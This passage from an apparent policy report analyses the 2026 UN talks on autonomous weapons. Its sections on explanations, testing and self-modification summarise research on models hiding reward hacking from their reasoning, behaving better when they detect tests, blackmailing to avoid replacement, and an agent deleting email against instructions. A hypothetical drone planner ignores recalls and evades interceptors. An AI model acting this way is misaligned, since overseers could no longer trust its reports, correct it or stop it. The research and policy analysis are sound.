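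Errors are harder to trace in weapons made of many parts. Conn (2025) points out that the components of an autonomous system interact, so an error or unexpected outcome in one can have "a domino effect" on another. If a faulty classifier passes a wrong label to a planner, the log of the attack will show the planner responding correctly to the label it received. An investigator has to trace the error back through several machines, which may belong to different units or countries.

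Companies and governments may also refuse to hand over the data. Before joining consensus, Turkey said that nobody should read the report as requiring states to share "proprietary technologies, source code or training data sets", according to the United Nations transcript. Other states are likely to take the same position on weapons they export. An army that buys a munition on these terms can log what the weapon did but can't trace its actions back to the training pictures, which contained the cause of the valley attack.

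Traceability would not have saved the ambulances in any case, because it works after an attack and the second and third munitions were already in the air. It is useful for stopping the same fault from killing people the following week, and for helping to establish who, if anyone, was to blame.

### What explanations reveal about an image recogniser

Explainability is the ability to give people an understandable and accurate account of why a system produced an output. These two requirements conflict: a complete record of a network's arithmetic is accurate but nobody can understand it, and a simple explanation such as "it looked like a radar" may be false.

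Italy told the group that explainability helps people find unintended bias in a system, and there is good evidence that it sometimes does. A common way to explain an image classifier's output is a heat map, which marks the parts of a picture that most influenced the label. In *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues used heat maps to show that a classifier that was good at recognising horses relied on a small source tag in the corner of many horse photographs. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a car, the classifier labelled the car a horse.

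The problem with the mast would have been harder to spot than the one with the photographer's tag. A tag has nothing to do with horses, so a reviewer who sees it highlighted on a heat map knows at once that something is wrong. But the masts were part of the radar vehicles, so a reviewer who saw one highlighted might well have approved the recogniser, thinking it was using a sensible feature.

Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested this kind of situation in *Post hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained image models to rely on misleading cues, then checked whether three families of explanation methods would reveal this to someone who did not know the cue. The methods were mostly ineffective, especially when the cue was hard to see, such as a blurred background. Some also wrongly suggested that sound models were relying on misleading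 cues.

An explanation is therefore most useful to a person who already suspects the actual problem. After the attack, three burnt ambulances with masts would have made the investigators suspicious, and a heat map could have confirmed the cause within minutes. Before the attack, the same heat map would have been filed as further reassurance. This evidence is consistent with France's view that total explainability "may not always be possible or necessary" for weapons that use machine learning, and with its wish to keep the word with a qualifier.

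### Whether language models explain themselves accurately

A language model that assigns targets to drones could give an officer what looks like a much better explanation than a heat map, because many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. If that reasoning actually produces the answer, the model is more explainable than any image recogniser. Researchers have spent much of the last two years studying how far it does.

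Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer, such as a remark that a professor favoured option A. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its written reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of these cases on average, and DeepSeek's R1 in 39 per cent. In the remaining cases, the models usually gave a plausible argument for an answer they had taken from the hint.

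The same team also trained models in artificial settings where they could earn a high score for a wrong answer by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. The models learned to exploit the flaw on more than 99 per cent of questions. In most of the settings, they mentioned doing so in their reasoning less than 2 per cent of the time. This is close to the case that matters for a weapon, because training can teach a model a shortcut that does not appear in its stated reasoning.

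The hints were artificial, but Iván Arcuschin and colleagues examined how often models mislead without such temptation in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025). They asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one river is longer than another and whether the second is longer than the first. A model that answers yes to both has contradicted itself, and if it does so systematically, with a plausible argument each time, the arguments can't be the real reason for its answers. The better models of early 2025 rarely misled in this way on ordinary questions. The rate was 0.37 per cent for DeepSeek's R1 and 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length, compared with 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini and 7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

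Another line of research compares a model's account of its reasoning with its internal computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the size of the answer, another worked out the last digit exactly, and the model combined the two. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the method children learn at school, adding the ones and carrying the one. It had learned this description from human text, separately from the method it used to add. The researchers said their tracing method gave satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so it cannot yet replace the model's own account.

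METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI systems, found evidence on the other side in a similar experiment in 2025. It gave models hints so complicated that a model could hardly use them without working through them in writing, and the models nearly always showed that work. This suggests that written reasoning is informative when the task is too hard to do without it, and less so when the model can reach the answer directly. Planning an attack with twenty drones may be hard enough to require written steps, but deciding whether a blurred shape is an ambulance probably is not.

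The Mythos 5 incident raises a different problem. The model's answers were easy to understand, but in replays it continued an attack that it usually called harmful and out of bounds when researchers asked about it separately. An officer who asked the model for its view of the rules would have received a good answer but learned little about what the model would do.

An explainability requirement could make matters worse if developers met it carelessly. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI penalised a model during training whenever its written reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. With enough of this training, the model learned to keep the intention out of its reasoning and went on cheating. If an arms company trained a planner to give explanations that military reviewers approve of, the planner might likewise learn to give explanations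 that win approval but don't reflect how it makes its choices. A sensible rule would therefore require explanations to be checked against the planner's behaviour, for instance by changing the facts it says it relied on and seeing whether its choice changes.

These findings concern language models, most of them older than the ones now in use, and none concerns a weapon. They do not show that explanations are worthless, but they support the cautious states on one point: in 2026 nobody could certify that a large learned system explains itself accurately. An unqualified demand for explainable weapons would therefore have excluded many such systems from targeting. Some supporters of the clause would have been content with that result, but most had told the group that they wanted something more modest.

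### Understanding anticipated effects

With the four words gone, the case for covering learned misbehaviour rests on the phrase "can be understood". That phrase now applies only to the weapon's use and anticipated effects, whereas the draft discussed on 2 September also covered its capabilities and limitations. The change fits the American argument that IHL does not require anyone to understand the weapon itself. Soldiers have long used weapons whose workings they could not explain. A gunner, for example, needs a table of a shell's range at each barrel elevation but does not need to understand metallurgy.

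The comparison with the gunner is a good one, but engineers know why a range table works, even if the gunner doesn't. The physics of a shell does not change from one valley to the next, so the gunner can trust the table between and slightly beyond the measured distances. By contrast, nobody knew which feature the radar recogniser relied on, so nobody had grounds to expect its test results to hold for vehicles that the tests had not included. To understand a learned weapon's effects "in different circumstances", an army needs either some knowledge of what the system relies on or a good reason to think that the circumstances resemble those of the tests.

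On this reading, the draft still covers much of what the supporters meant by predictability, even without the word. Stop Killer Robots made nearly the same argument in March, saying that understanding effects depends on the four properties. A state could use the phrase to question a supplier about untested conditions. An army that had never considered other vehicles with masts would struggle to show that it understood what its munition would do among them.

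The drafting history supports the contrary reading. Delegations discussed the four words at length and then removed them, while keeping more general language. Lawyers often treat such a deletion as evidence that the parties did not want the rule, and the United States, Russia or China could argue that reading predictability into "can be understood" restores what the group removed. Supporters of reading it in could answer that Russia objected to undefined terms and Turkey to an absolute standard, and that neither objection applies to a requirement to understand. That answer works less well against China, which wanted to leave such matters to each state.

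The passive phrase also doesn't specify who must understand the effects. *The Black Box, Unlocked* treats a system's understandability as relative to a particular person, varying with that person's training and the time available. The developers may understand a recogniser fairly well, the army's test engineers less well, and the commander only through a manual. If any one person's understanding of the effects is enough, a supplier could meet the standard while telling the buyer very little.

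The surviving phrase is harder to read as requiring traceability, because "anticipated" refers to what is expected before an attack, while traceability is about being able to examine the attack afterwards. An army could anticipate a weapon's likely effects, be wrong, and have no records from which to learn why. The elements still contain measures on responsibility and accountability, but those will be difficult to apply to an image-recognition system if nobody kept its images.

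## Testing and legal review

Most of what an army knows about the effects of a machine-learning weapon comes from trials. Military lawyers rely on the trial results when they decide whether soldiers may use the weapon, and under what conditions. Paragraph 37 of the adopted elements covers this legal review. The drafts covered testing in the next paragraph, among the measures that states "should" take.

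### How a legal review works

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". Each state chooses its own procedure. Typically, a lawyer or a small committee gathers the technical description, the planned uses and the test results. The reviewers check whether a treaty bans this type of weapon, and whether it inherently causes unnecessary suffering or cannot be aimed at a military target. If the weapon passes, they consider which uses would still be unlawful. They can approve the weapon, reject it, ask for more tests, or attach conditions such as a ban on using it near towns.

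The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons, Means and Methods of Warfare* (2006) advises states to start early, while the design can still change, and to consult engineers and doctors as well as lawyers. A state that buys a weapon abroad must also review it. This review matters for machine-learning systems because the buyer's roads and vehicles may look very different from the seller's.

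Reviewers assess a weapon's normal or expected use. They do not have to foresee every misuse, since soldiers can misuse almost any weapon. This limit makes sense for a rifle, but it does not apply to the munition over the invented valley, because its flight was a normal use. The reviewers would have had good test results for that use, but nothing in their documents about masts.

In a 2016 paper for the CCW's informal meetings, the ICRC said that reviewing an autonomous weapon requires fully understanding its capabilities and foreseeing its effects. It warned that this might become harder as the weapons became more complex. *Article 36 Reviews* (2017), by Vincent Boulanin and Maaike Verbruggen of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), takes a similar view and treats testing as a central difficulty in reviewing autonomous weapons. A lawyer reading a test report usually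 can't judge whether the testers chose the right tests.

Outsiders can't easily judge states' legal reviews, because Article 36 does not require states to publish them and only a minority of parties have disclosed a formal procedure. The draft paragraph encouraged states to exchange their review practices voluntarily, and Britain considered this the most valuable part of the paragraph.

### Who has to carry one out

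Some 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I, including Russia and China. The United States, India, Israel, Pakistan and Turkey have not, so Article 36 does not bind them as a treaty rule. But membership does not reliably show whether a state reviews its weapons. The Pentagon has required legal reviews since 1974, three years before the protocol was adopted. According to the United Nations transcript of 2 September 2026, Ukraine's delegate said that some states outside the protocol have effective review procedures while some parties have none. Ukraine regards review as an emerging standard that the elements could help to develop.

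The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS said only that states "should" conduct legal reviews. Stop Killer Robots (2026) noted in March that parties to Additional Protocol I are already legally obliged to conduct them. By September the draft said "must" and, at the request of several states, listed the same stages as Article 36 of the protocol. Turkey objected to using language from a treaty it had not joined and asked for "should". The United States also opposed "must", according to United Nations records. Pakistan, another state outside the protocol, supported the stricter text.

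The American delegate suggested using one of the group's 2019 guiding principles instead. That principle contains "must", but it opens with "In accordance with States' obligations under international law", so a state can read it as requiring only what it is already obliged to do. The final text seems to take a similar approach. According to the United Nations transcript, the chair said on 3 September that he had amended the paragraph to address "varying national obligations". Paragraph 37 seems to have kept "must", but the transcript also records Turkey saying the next day that each state would conduct reviews in accordance with its own obligations.

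Paragraph 37 therefore repeats an existing duty for parties to the protocol, and it may add nothing for Turkey. For learned misbehaviour, whether it adds a duty probably matters less than what the reviewers examine and how often.

### When a modified weapon needs a new review

Developers may retrain a target recogniser every month, whereas a gun barrel may stay the same for thirty years. Acheson reports that participants in a January 2026 consultation raised the point that AI systems are continuously updated. The draft therefore had a separate subparagraph on modifications, which covered changes to how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or to its anticipated effects. Pakistan said this mattered more for autonomous systems than for any earlier weapon. Russia wanted to delete the subparagraph because it thought the ordinary duty of review already covered modifications.

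Most of the argument was about how large a change had to be to trigger a review. The December draft required a "significant" impact, and the draft that delegates discussed on 2 September required a "substantial" one. The United Arab Emirates liked "substantial" because it would spare states an automatic review after every minor change. Belgium and Mexico had concerns about the word, and Britain and Mozambique preferred "material". The chair used "material" throughout the next day's draft, saying that "substantially" was unhelpfully ambiguous.

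The three words are close in ordinary English, but "material" suits learned systems best. "Substantial" suggests the size of a change. Lawyers use "material" for something that could affect a decision, and Britain said the term was already familiar in legal review. Retraining that alters the recogniser's answers on only one picture in 500 is a small change, but it could well change the reviewers' decision if those pictures all show ambulances.

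The United States proposed instead that states review a modification if it could make every use of the weapon unlawful, or could "substantially change the circumstances in which it may lawfully be used". This test excludes changes in performance that have no legal consequence. It would still cover retraining that made a recogniser unsafe around ambulances, but only if someone realised the retraining could have that effect.

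It is hard to say in advance whether routine retraining counts as a material change. Suppose developers retrain the recogniser with new pictures and its accuracy on 10,000 test images rises from 97 to 98 per cent. Mistakes fall from 300 to 200, but the new version may have corrected 250 of the old mistakes and introduced 150 new ones. Engineers call these new mistakes negative flips, and the improved average does not show them. A commander who had learned where the old version was weak would now be partly wrong about where the new one is.

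Retraining a system on the same pictures can change it in ways that ordinary tests miss. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), Alexander D'Amour and colleagues trained an image classifier 50 times, changing only the random numbers used in training. The 50 versions scored almost the same on ordinary pictures, but their scores differed much more on degraded pictures, such as pixelated ones, which are closer to what a drone's camera sees through smoke.

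The threshold is therefore somewhat circular, because an owner has to test the retrained weapon to learn whether the change was material, and that testing is much of what a new review would involve. A workable reading would require new tests after any change to the trained part that selects targets, and a new legal review only if the results or the conditions of use had changed. On this reading, a new map display would not need legal review, but a new camera might, because it changes the pictures the recogniser receives even though the recogniser itself is unchanged. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomous weapons had a similar testing requirement, which called for new tests after further changes to a system to check that they had not degraded critical safety features.

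Aurel Sari suggests on EJIL: Talk! that the individual sensors and computers in a network may need legal review. If so, retraining one classifier that serves ten units could reopen the reviews of ten weapon systems.

No version of the threshold covers a weapon that stays the same while its surroundings change. If the army moves its munitions to a country where ambulances carry masts, the old test results no longer apply, even though nobody has modified the munitions.

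### What makes a simulation realistic

The July 2026 draft called for testing in "realistic" and variable operational environments, and the ICRC wanted to keep that wording. In August, the chair suggested a version that mentioned simulations but dropped "realistic". He told delegates that the wording had changed over time to keep testing within simulations, so that armies would not use a battlefield as a testing ground. He also thought it was unclear what would make a simulation realistic.

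Australia asked for the word to be restored. Mexico said that tests had to reflect the unpredictability of real combat, and Ukraine said that simulations had to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. The United Arab Emirates suggested the phrase "anticipated operational conditions". Britain wanted to add "when necessary" because it doubted that simulations were always needed, since other tests can sometimes establish how a weapon will perform.

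The ICRC also proposed referring to representativeness, which Mexico could accept. This term suits a learned system better than "realistic". A simulator could render the valley in full detail but show masts only on radars. It would look realistic, but its vehicles would not be representative of the ones the munition will meet. The Emirati phrase has a related weakness, because people are already likely to test the conditions they anticipate.

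Britain's amendment is reasonable for a fuse, which engineers can test on a bench. It is riskier for a mission planner. A live trial of a recall that arrives seconds before impact is expensive and dangerous, while a simulator could run that case thousands of times. But the planner's developers had trained it in a simulator that left that case out, so testing it in the same simulator would miss it too.

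The most representative pictures come from war. An army can learn a lot by keeping camera footage from ordinary operations, without treating the battlefield as a testing ground, but the difference is hard to see once it launches unproven weapons partly to collect footage.

### How much a clean test record proves

None of the wordings delegates exchanged specified how many trials a weapon should pass or what failure rate would be acceptable.

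Suppose a weapon has the same unknown probability p of failing in each of n independent trials. The chance that it passes them all is (1 − p)ⁿ. For large n, this chance is 5 per cent when p is about 3/n (the 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20). Any higher failure rate would make a clean record even less likely, so statisticians call 3/n the 95 per cent upper bound on p.

After 300 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 1 per cent. The true rate may be much lower, or even zero, but it could also be just under 1 per cent. At that rate, an army that launched 3,000 of these weapons could expect nearly 30 failures. Bringing the bound below one in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials without a failure, or about 47,000 if one trial fails.

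Reviewers also have to weigh a low failure rate against the number of engagements. If a weapon has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing in each engagement, the chance of at least one failure over 1,000 independent engagements is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent.

If each munition cost $50,000 (an invented price), destroying 30,000 of them in trials would cost $1.5 billion. Testers can save most of that by flying without warheads or by showing the recogniser recorded video. But frames from the same flight are not independent, because they show much the same vehicles in the same light. Thirty flights with 1,000 frames each provide 30,000 pictures. If the errors on any two frames from a flight have a correlation of 0.5, a standard correction makes those pictures equivalent to roughly 60 independent trials. The upper bound on the error rate is then about 5 per cent, when the tester may have believed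 it was one in 10,000.

Updates cause a similar problem, because a clean record strictly applies only to the version that produced it. Developers can run each new version on the same stored pictures overnight, which takes little effort and is worth doing. But if they keep adjusting the recogniser until it passes, the pictures gradually become part of its training, and each clean result is weaker evidence that it will work on new pictures.

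### Different conditions and identical copies

The bound applies only to the conditions of the trials. If r is the recogniser's failure rate on ordinary vehicles, s its failure rate on vehicles that have a mast but are not radars, and m the share of the latter in the field, the overall failure rate is (1 − m)r + ms. If no such masted vehicle appeared in the trials, 30,000 trials without a failure lower the bound on r to one in 10,000 but provide no evidence about s. If the recogniser always mistakes these vehicles for radars and they make up 2 per cent of the traffic, the failure rate in the field is at least 2 per cent, 200 times the bound.

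More trials help only if the missing case has some chance of appearing. If one test scene in 1,000 had included an ambulance with a mast, 300 trials would have missed it about 74 per cent of the time, but 30,000 would almost certainly have found it. The invented test set had no such scenes, so no number of trials would have been enough.

Identical copies create another problem, because their failures can be independent in trials but not in use. An army might carry out 1,000 engagements in a day with the weapon that fails once in 1,000 engagements. If failures are independent, the army can expect an average of one a day, and the chance of more than five in a day is about six in 10,000. The average is the same if failures happen only under some condition, such as low sun on wet metal, that occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes every copy fail. But then all 1,000 engagements fail on that day,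 and none fail on the other 999 days.

The second weapon would look better for most of its service life. A week-long test campaign would very probably find no failures, however many flights it included, because all of the flights would share a few days' weather. A tester with money for 1,000 flights would therefore usually learn more from ten flights in each of 100 varied settings than from 1,000 on one range.

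### Models that recognise tests

All of these calculations assume that being tested does not change how a system behaves. That assumption is now doubtful for some language models.

For *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models to tell the two apart. They scored the answers on the same kind of measure as in the X-ray study, where guessing gives 0.5. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 0.83, and people scored 0.92. Models did better on transcripts of agents carrying out tasks than on ordinary conversations.

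A model's ability to recognise a test matters if it changes how the model behaves. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 control of a fictional company's email, where it learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. They also told it to consider whether the situation was a test. The model blackmailed the executive in 55.1 per cent of the runs in which it concluded that the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those in which it concluded that it was being tested.

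The model itself divided these runs into real and test cases, so some other difference between them could explain part of the gap. Bronson Schoen and colleagues addressed this in *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI. They trained OpenAI's o3 model against taking covert actions, such as hiding information from its users, and the rate of these actions fell from 13 per cent to 0.4 per cent. The trained model also mentioned more often that it might be under evaluation. Making models more aware of the evaluation reduced covert behaviour, and making them less aware increased it. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore have come from the model recognising the tests.

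The problem persists in newer models. In the UK AI Security Institute's 2026 hacking exercises, GPT-6 Astra usually identified its tool results as fabricated, but it still attacked the forbidden third party in about a third of runs. A model may behave worse when it detects that nobody real can be hurt, so test recognition can also make a system look more dangerous than it would be in the field.

If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, testers can underestimate how often it fails. Suppose a model fails in 1 per cent of real cases, recognises 99 per cent of tests and never fails in a test it recognises. Its failure rate under test will be about 0.01 per cent, a hundred times too low. Running more tests of the same sort would make the testers more confident in the wrong figure. They need tests that the model cannot distinguish from real use, or evidence from other sources, such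 as records of its use in operations.

### Whether a narrow weapon could do this

An image recogniser cannot detect that it is being tested, so the blackmail experiment has little bearing on it. It can still perform differently on a test range because the light or background is different, but that is an ordinary failure to generalise, and training it on more varied pictures would help.

A mission planner trained by trial and error is a less clear case. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman et al., 2018) describes an experiment showing that a system can behave differently under test without language or a concept of testing. The biologist Charles Ofria was studying small computer programs that copied themselves and mutated. He wanted to eliminate mutations that made them copy faster, so he tested each mutant in a separate environment and removed the fast ones. The programs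 evolved to stop copying when they received the inputs used in the test environment. When Ofria made those inputs resemble the normal ones, some programs evolved to speed up only at random, so they sometimes passed the test.

Ofria's programs did this without understanding anything. He removed programs that copied themselves quickly under test, which left those that copied slowly under test and quickly elsewhere. An army applies a similar pressure when it repeatedly retrains a planning system until it passes a fixed set of trials. The pressure is weaker if the developers keep the final trials secret from the training team, vary them, and investigate failures before retraining. There is no public evidence that a fielded weapon has learned to behave well only under test.

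A language model that assigns targets to drones is the most likely of the three to recognise a test. Its training data includes a great deal about military exercises and AI evaluations, and a simulated war may contain many signs that it is not real.

### Whether continuous review would be enough

*Human Responsibility and Accountability* (Horan, Ellison and Spangenberg, 2026) examines what the adopted elements mean for arms manufacturers. The report, written for the Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch think tank, came out on 9 November. It calls for continuous legal review of materially modified systems, stronger technical standards, and a structured way for companies and independent experts to inform future rules.

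There is a good case for treating approval as provisional. An army could use a new recogniser first over empty desert, then in small numbers elsewhere, and compare the camera images with the training pictures. If unfamiliar vehicles began to appear, it could suspend flights until testers had checked the recogniser on them. Each failure would become a new test for all later versions. Aviation became much safer through a similar process, although engineers never proved in advance that an airliner could not crash. A munition using the recogniser might still hit an ambulance, but the army would have a chance to find the fault before launching three thousand of them.

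The argument against relying on trials is that they can certify a system's performance but not its goals. If every recall in the trials arrives when the target is already out of reach, repeating the trials after each update will never show whether the planner obeys a recall when the target is still within reach. A single trial under that condition could show this, but somebody has to think of running it. Continuous review gives people more chances to think of such a trial, and field records provide ideas that no committee would have had.

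Testing and legal review work best when the first failures are small and visible. With a single munition carrying a small warhead, they usually would be, though still terrible for the people in an ambulance hit by mistake. If an army launches thousands of identical copies together, or lets one model coordinate a whole attack, the first failure may be the largest. Safety would then have to depend more on independent physical limits than on review.

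Continuous review also depends on companies, which hold most of the training data and write the updates. Horan and colleagues find that the elements place few direct obligations on companies, and Human Rights Watch reports that the final text removed references to design and development. States can also reach companies through procurement. In March 2026, SIPRI presented delegates with a report on how states buy military AI. In its description of the event, UNODA says that procurement is the phase in which states conduct legal reviews and assurance checks. It adds that states are changing their procurement processes to adopt military AI faster, which could leave less time for those reviews and checks.

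A buyer has the most leverage before it signs the contract. It can require the supplier to describe the training images, report every time it retrains the system, and hand over records of earlier failures. If the supplier refuses to share its data, the buyer can still insist on running its own trials with local vehicles that the developers have never seen.

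## Limits on self-modification and the power to switch off

Trials can miss a fault, so an army also needs ways to contain and stop a faulty weapon. Paragraph 36 of the adopted elements lists such measures. It comes closer than any other paragraph to describing a loss of control, because it deals with weapons that change their own missions and weapons that people need to switch off.

The December 2025 draft from the GGE on LAWS contained five such measures. Delegates changed all of them or tried to.

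| Measure | December 2025 | Changes by September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chain of command | a human assesses legal obligations, with regard for ethics | split in two, reference to ethics cut |
| Operational limits | target types, duration, area, number of engagements | number of engagements deleted |
| Self-modification | no significant change to mission parameters without human intervention | "significantly" became "substantially", then "material" |
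| Deactivation | timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction or a similar mechanism | United States and China sought looser wording |
| Perimeter | a defined perimeter, military objects only | no longer a separate measure |

The clause on self-modification is now paragraph 36(d). Early in the final week, it barred a system from substantially modifying its mission parameters "unless such modification is executed or authorized by a human", as Israel's delegate quoted it in the United Nations transcript. On 3 September the chair, in den Bosch, replaced "substantially" with "material" and described his other changes to the clause as mainly stylistic. The adopted clause therefore very probably bars material changes to the mission parameters unless a human makes or authorises them. The deactivation measure probably survived too, since Human Rights Watch did not list it among the measures dropped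 from the final text.

Delegations disagreed about whether a state has to take all these measures. The ICRC said that every autonomous weapon requires all of them, though the details will vary. Israel, Australia and Canada read them as examples. Pakistan's delegate said, "If we cannot make it mandatory, let's not make it optional either." The chair's wording was roughly in line with this, since it introduced the list by stating what measures of control "include". Turkey left paragraph 36 out of its list of paragraphs that use "must", but that list was incomplete.

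The American delegation considered three measures always necessary: a responsible chain of command, an assessment of the expected effects, and steps to limit civilian harm. It said switching a weapon off or intervening during its operation is sometimes not feasible, and that the self-modification clause raised practical and legal problems. The United States was therefore least willing to accept as general requirements the measures most relevant to a loss of control.

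### From "human judgement and control" to "control and human judgment"

The December draft called for "context-appropriate human judgement and control", which the United States had long resisted. According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, Britain accepted the American point that IHL does not expressly require human control, but replied that armies cannot comply with IHL without it. In March 2026 the United States instead proposed "good faith human judgement and care" (Varella 2026, in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 2*), which many delegations considered too weak.

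Before the final week, the chair offered a compromise that reversed the order to "control and human judgment". Israel, Britain, Australia and Japan supported it. Israel argued that the old phrase encouraged people to think it required continuous human control over a weapon in operation. Norway regarded the old phrase as a major concession already, so it was very sceptical of the reversal, but it would consider the new order as part of a package. Pakistan, Sri Lanka and China preferred the original order.

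The new phrase applies "human" only to "judgment", while the old one applied it to both nouns. Pakistan warned that this could suggest "a machine could control itself". Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement delivered on 1 September, also urged states to attach "human" to both words. The chair's draft partly addressed this concern by adding that human beings exercise the control, directly or indirectly.

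Pakistan's worry was plausible. Finland's delegate told the group that every weapon reaches a point after which people can no longer call off an attack, but that the "onboard intelligence and self-control of the system" could still do so. That would be useful, but in the invented valley the munition could have aborted its attack only if its recogniser had identified the vehicle as an ambulance, and the recogniser had just labelled it a radar.

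A bigger disagreement was over what people must be able to do after launch. The chair's draft let people exercise control indirectly "provided they determine", from the anticipated effects, that the attack will comply with IHL. Pakistan objected that a state could satisfy this paragraph by making that determination in good faith, even if it could not restrain the weapon afterwards. Its delegate distinguished care, a standard of conduct, from capacity, an ability to act. The commander in the valley had taken care but lacked the capacity to stop the second and third munitions.

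Ireland proposed that people should remain able to act on their judgement throughout the weapon's operation. Singapore replied that air-defence systems have only seconds to react, too little time for a human to intervene. Norway answered that the proposal did not require constant control, only that a person be able to apply a judgement to the weapon at the moment the law requires one. Norway also wanted the text to mention reassessment when circumstances change. That fits the hypothetical drone whose planner ignored its recall. Headquarters had reassessed the attack after the enemy unit surrendered, but could not stop it.

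According to the United Nations transcript, Turkey gave a narrower reading on 4 September, saying that references to control and human judgment create no legal standard beyond existing international humanitarian law and do not require constant direct control. A week later, Russia said that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves.

The wording may also matter outside Geneva. Varella reports that the alleged text of OpenAI's 2026 agreement with the Pentagon rules out using OpenAI's system to independently direct autonomous weapons "where law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control". If states agree that the law requires only judgment and care, such a clause restricts less.

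### What counts as changing a mission

The self-modification clause is aimed mainly at learning in the field. Suppose a drone adjusts its recogniser after each strike, using its own assessment of whether the strike succeeded. If it mistakes a burning lorry for a destroyed radar, it may become more likely to attack lorries. After a week, it could be attacking targets its commander never authorised. The December draft mentioned "real-time machine learning" for this reason, although the delegates who discussed the clause in September did not mention that phrase.

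China feared that the clause would require constant human control and prevent people from giving a weapon reliable authority in advance. Israel wanted to prohibit only modifications that would violate IHL, since a system might lawfully update itself within limits people had already set. Under Israel's wording, the weapon or its designers would have to predict whether a change would be lawful, and that is harder to check than whether a person approved it.

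Belgium thought the clause was too loose. "A human" could be anyone, including a manufacturer's employee who approves a change the weapon proposes. Belgium asked for "a human operating the system" instead. Even this wording would guarantee little if the operator received a hundred requests an hour and approved them all.

Developers often freeze a model before release, meaning that they stop training it and keep its internal numbers fixed. This makes testing easier because the tested version is the one in use. Both of the invented weapons were frozen. The munition always relied on masts, and the planner was as likely to ignore a recall when it was new as it was later. Neither weapon modified anything, so the clause does not cover them. The clause guards against a real danger, that a weapon's behavior will change after testing, but a frozen system can have the wrong goal from the start.

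The word "parameters" adds to the difficulty because it has two meanings. Commanders use it for mission settings such as an area, a time limit and a type of target, while machine-learning engineers use it for the internal numbers that training adjusts. A drone could change thousands of those numbers in flight while the screen at headquarters still showed the same mission settings.

Whether the drone had then modified its mission depends on what the target setting is. If the setting is the phrase "air-defence radars", the drone has not changed it. If the setting is the set of objects that the drone will attack, the drone has changed it by retraining its recogniser. The second interpretation fits the purpose of the clause better, because people authorise an attack on certain objects, not on whatever a label comes to mean. Even under that interpretation, the clause would not cover the original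 munition, because the objects it would attack had always included vehicles with masts.

A language model can reinterpret its instructions without retraining. For example, a commander might order a planning model to "degrade enemy air defences", and the model might add a power station to the target list because the station powers the radars. Some officers would consider this a sensible reading of the order and others a serious departure from it. If the order had listed radar vehicles and launchers, adding a power station would clearly be a change. The clause therefore restricts a model more when the original authorisation is more specific.

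An AI agent can also lose its instructions during a task. In February 2026 Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, described how an OpenClaw agent, a program that carries out tasks on a user's computer, began deleting her email even though she had told it to get her approval before acting. By her account, the software lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the long task. Messages from her phone did not stop it, so she ran to the computer to stop it. A military planning program that lost an instruction such as "do not cross the river" in this way would have changed its own limits, even though its internal parameters stayed the same and nobody intended the change.

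Turkey's reading leaves such systems more room. Turkey stated that paragraph 36(d) does not preclude autonomous functions within mission parameters that a human has previously authorised, "including for self-protection and navigation". This is sensible for navigation, since a drone that needed permission to fly around a hill would be impractical. Self-protection is riskier when the weapon has a learned planner. If headquarters sent an interceptor to bring down a drone that had ignored its recall, evading the interceptor would count as self-protection in an ordinary sense, and the drone could do it without changing any of its mission parameters.

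### Limits on targets, area and number

Operational limits can contain a weapon even when nobody knows what its software has learned. The ICRC pointed out that the draft set no maximum area or flight time and required only that users be able to impose limits. The United States, unusually, found this too weak. Its delegate said that being able to limit a weapon's effects does not satisfy IHL, and that people must actually limit them where the rules require it.

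China found the references to scale, duration and geographical scope too restrictive and wanted to keep only the reference to types of targets. For a learned weapon, that would leave only the least dependable limit. Fuel and independent circuits can limit how long and where the weapon operates, but usually only the recogniser, which failed in the valley, can restrict it to certain types of targets.

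Early in the final week, the chair deleted the reference to the number of engagements because the scale of the operation already covered it. Denmark welcomed the deletion. The ICRC, Nigeria and Norway asked the chair to restore the reference, and Norway said an army could require new authorisation after a certain number of engagements. On 3 September, the chair said the paragraph was essentially in line with the group's 2023 report, according to the United Nations transcript. That report lists targets, duration, geographical scope and scale, but not the number of engagements, so the reference probably stayed out.

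A limit on engagements is particularly useful against a fault that many weapons share. Suppose an army launches n munitions with the same faulty recogniser over a region full of vehicles with masts, and all of them attack the wrong thing. Without a pause, there will be n wrongful attacks. If the army holds the rest back after every k attacks until a person has looked at the results, somebody has a chance to notice the fault after the first k, however many munitions were launched.

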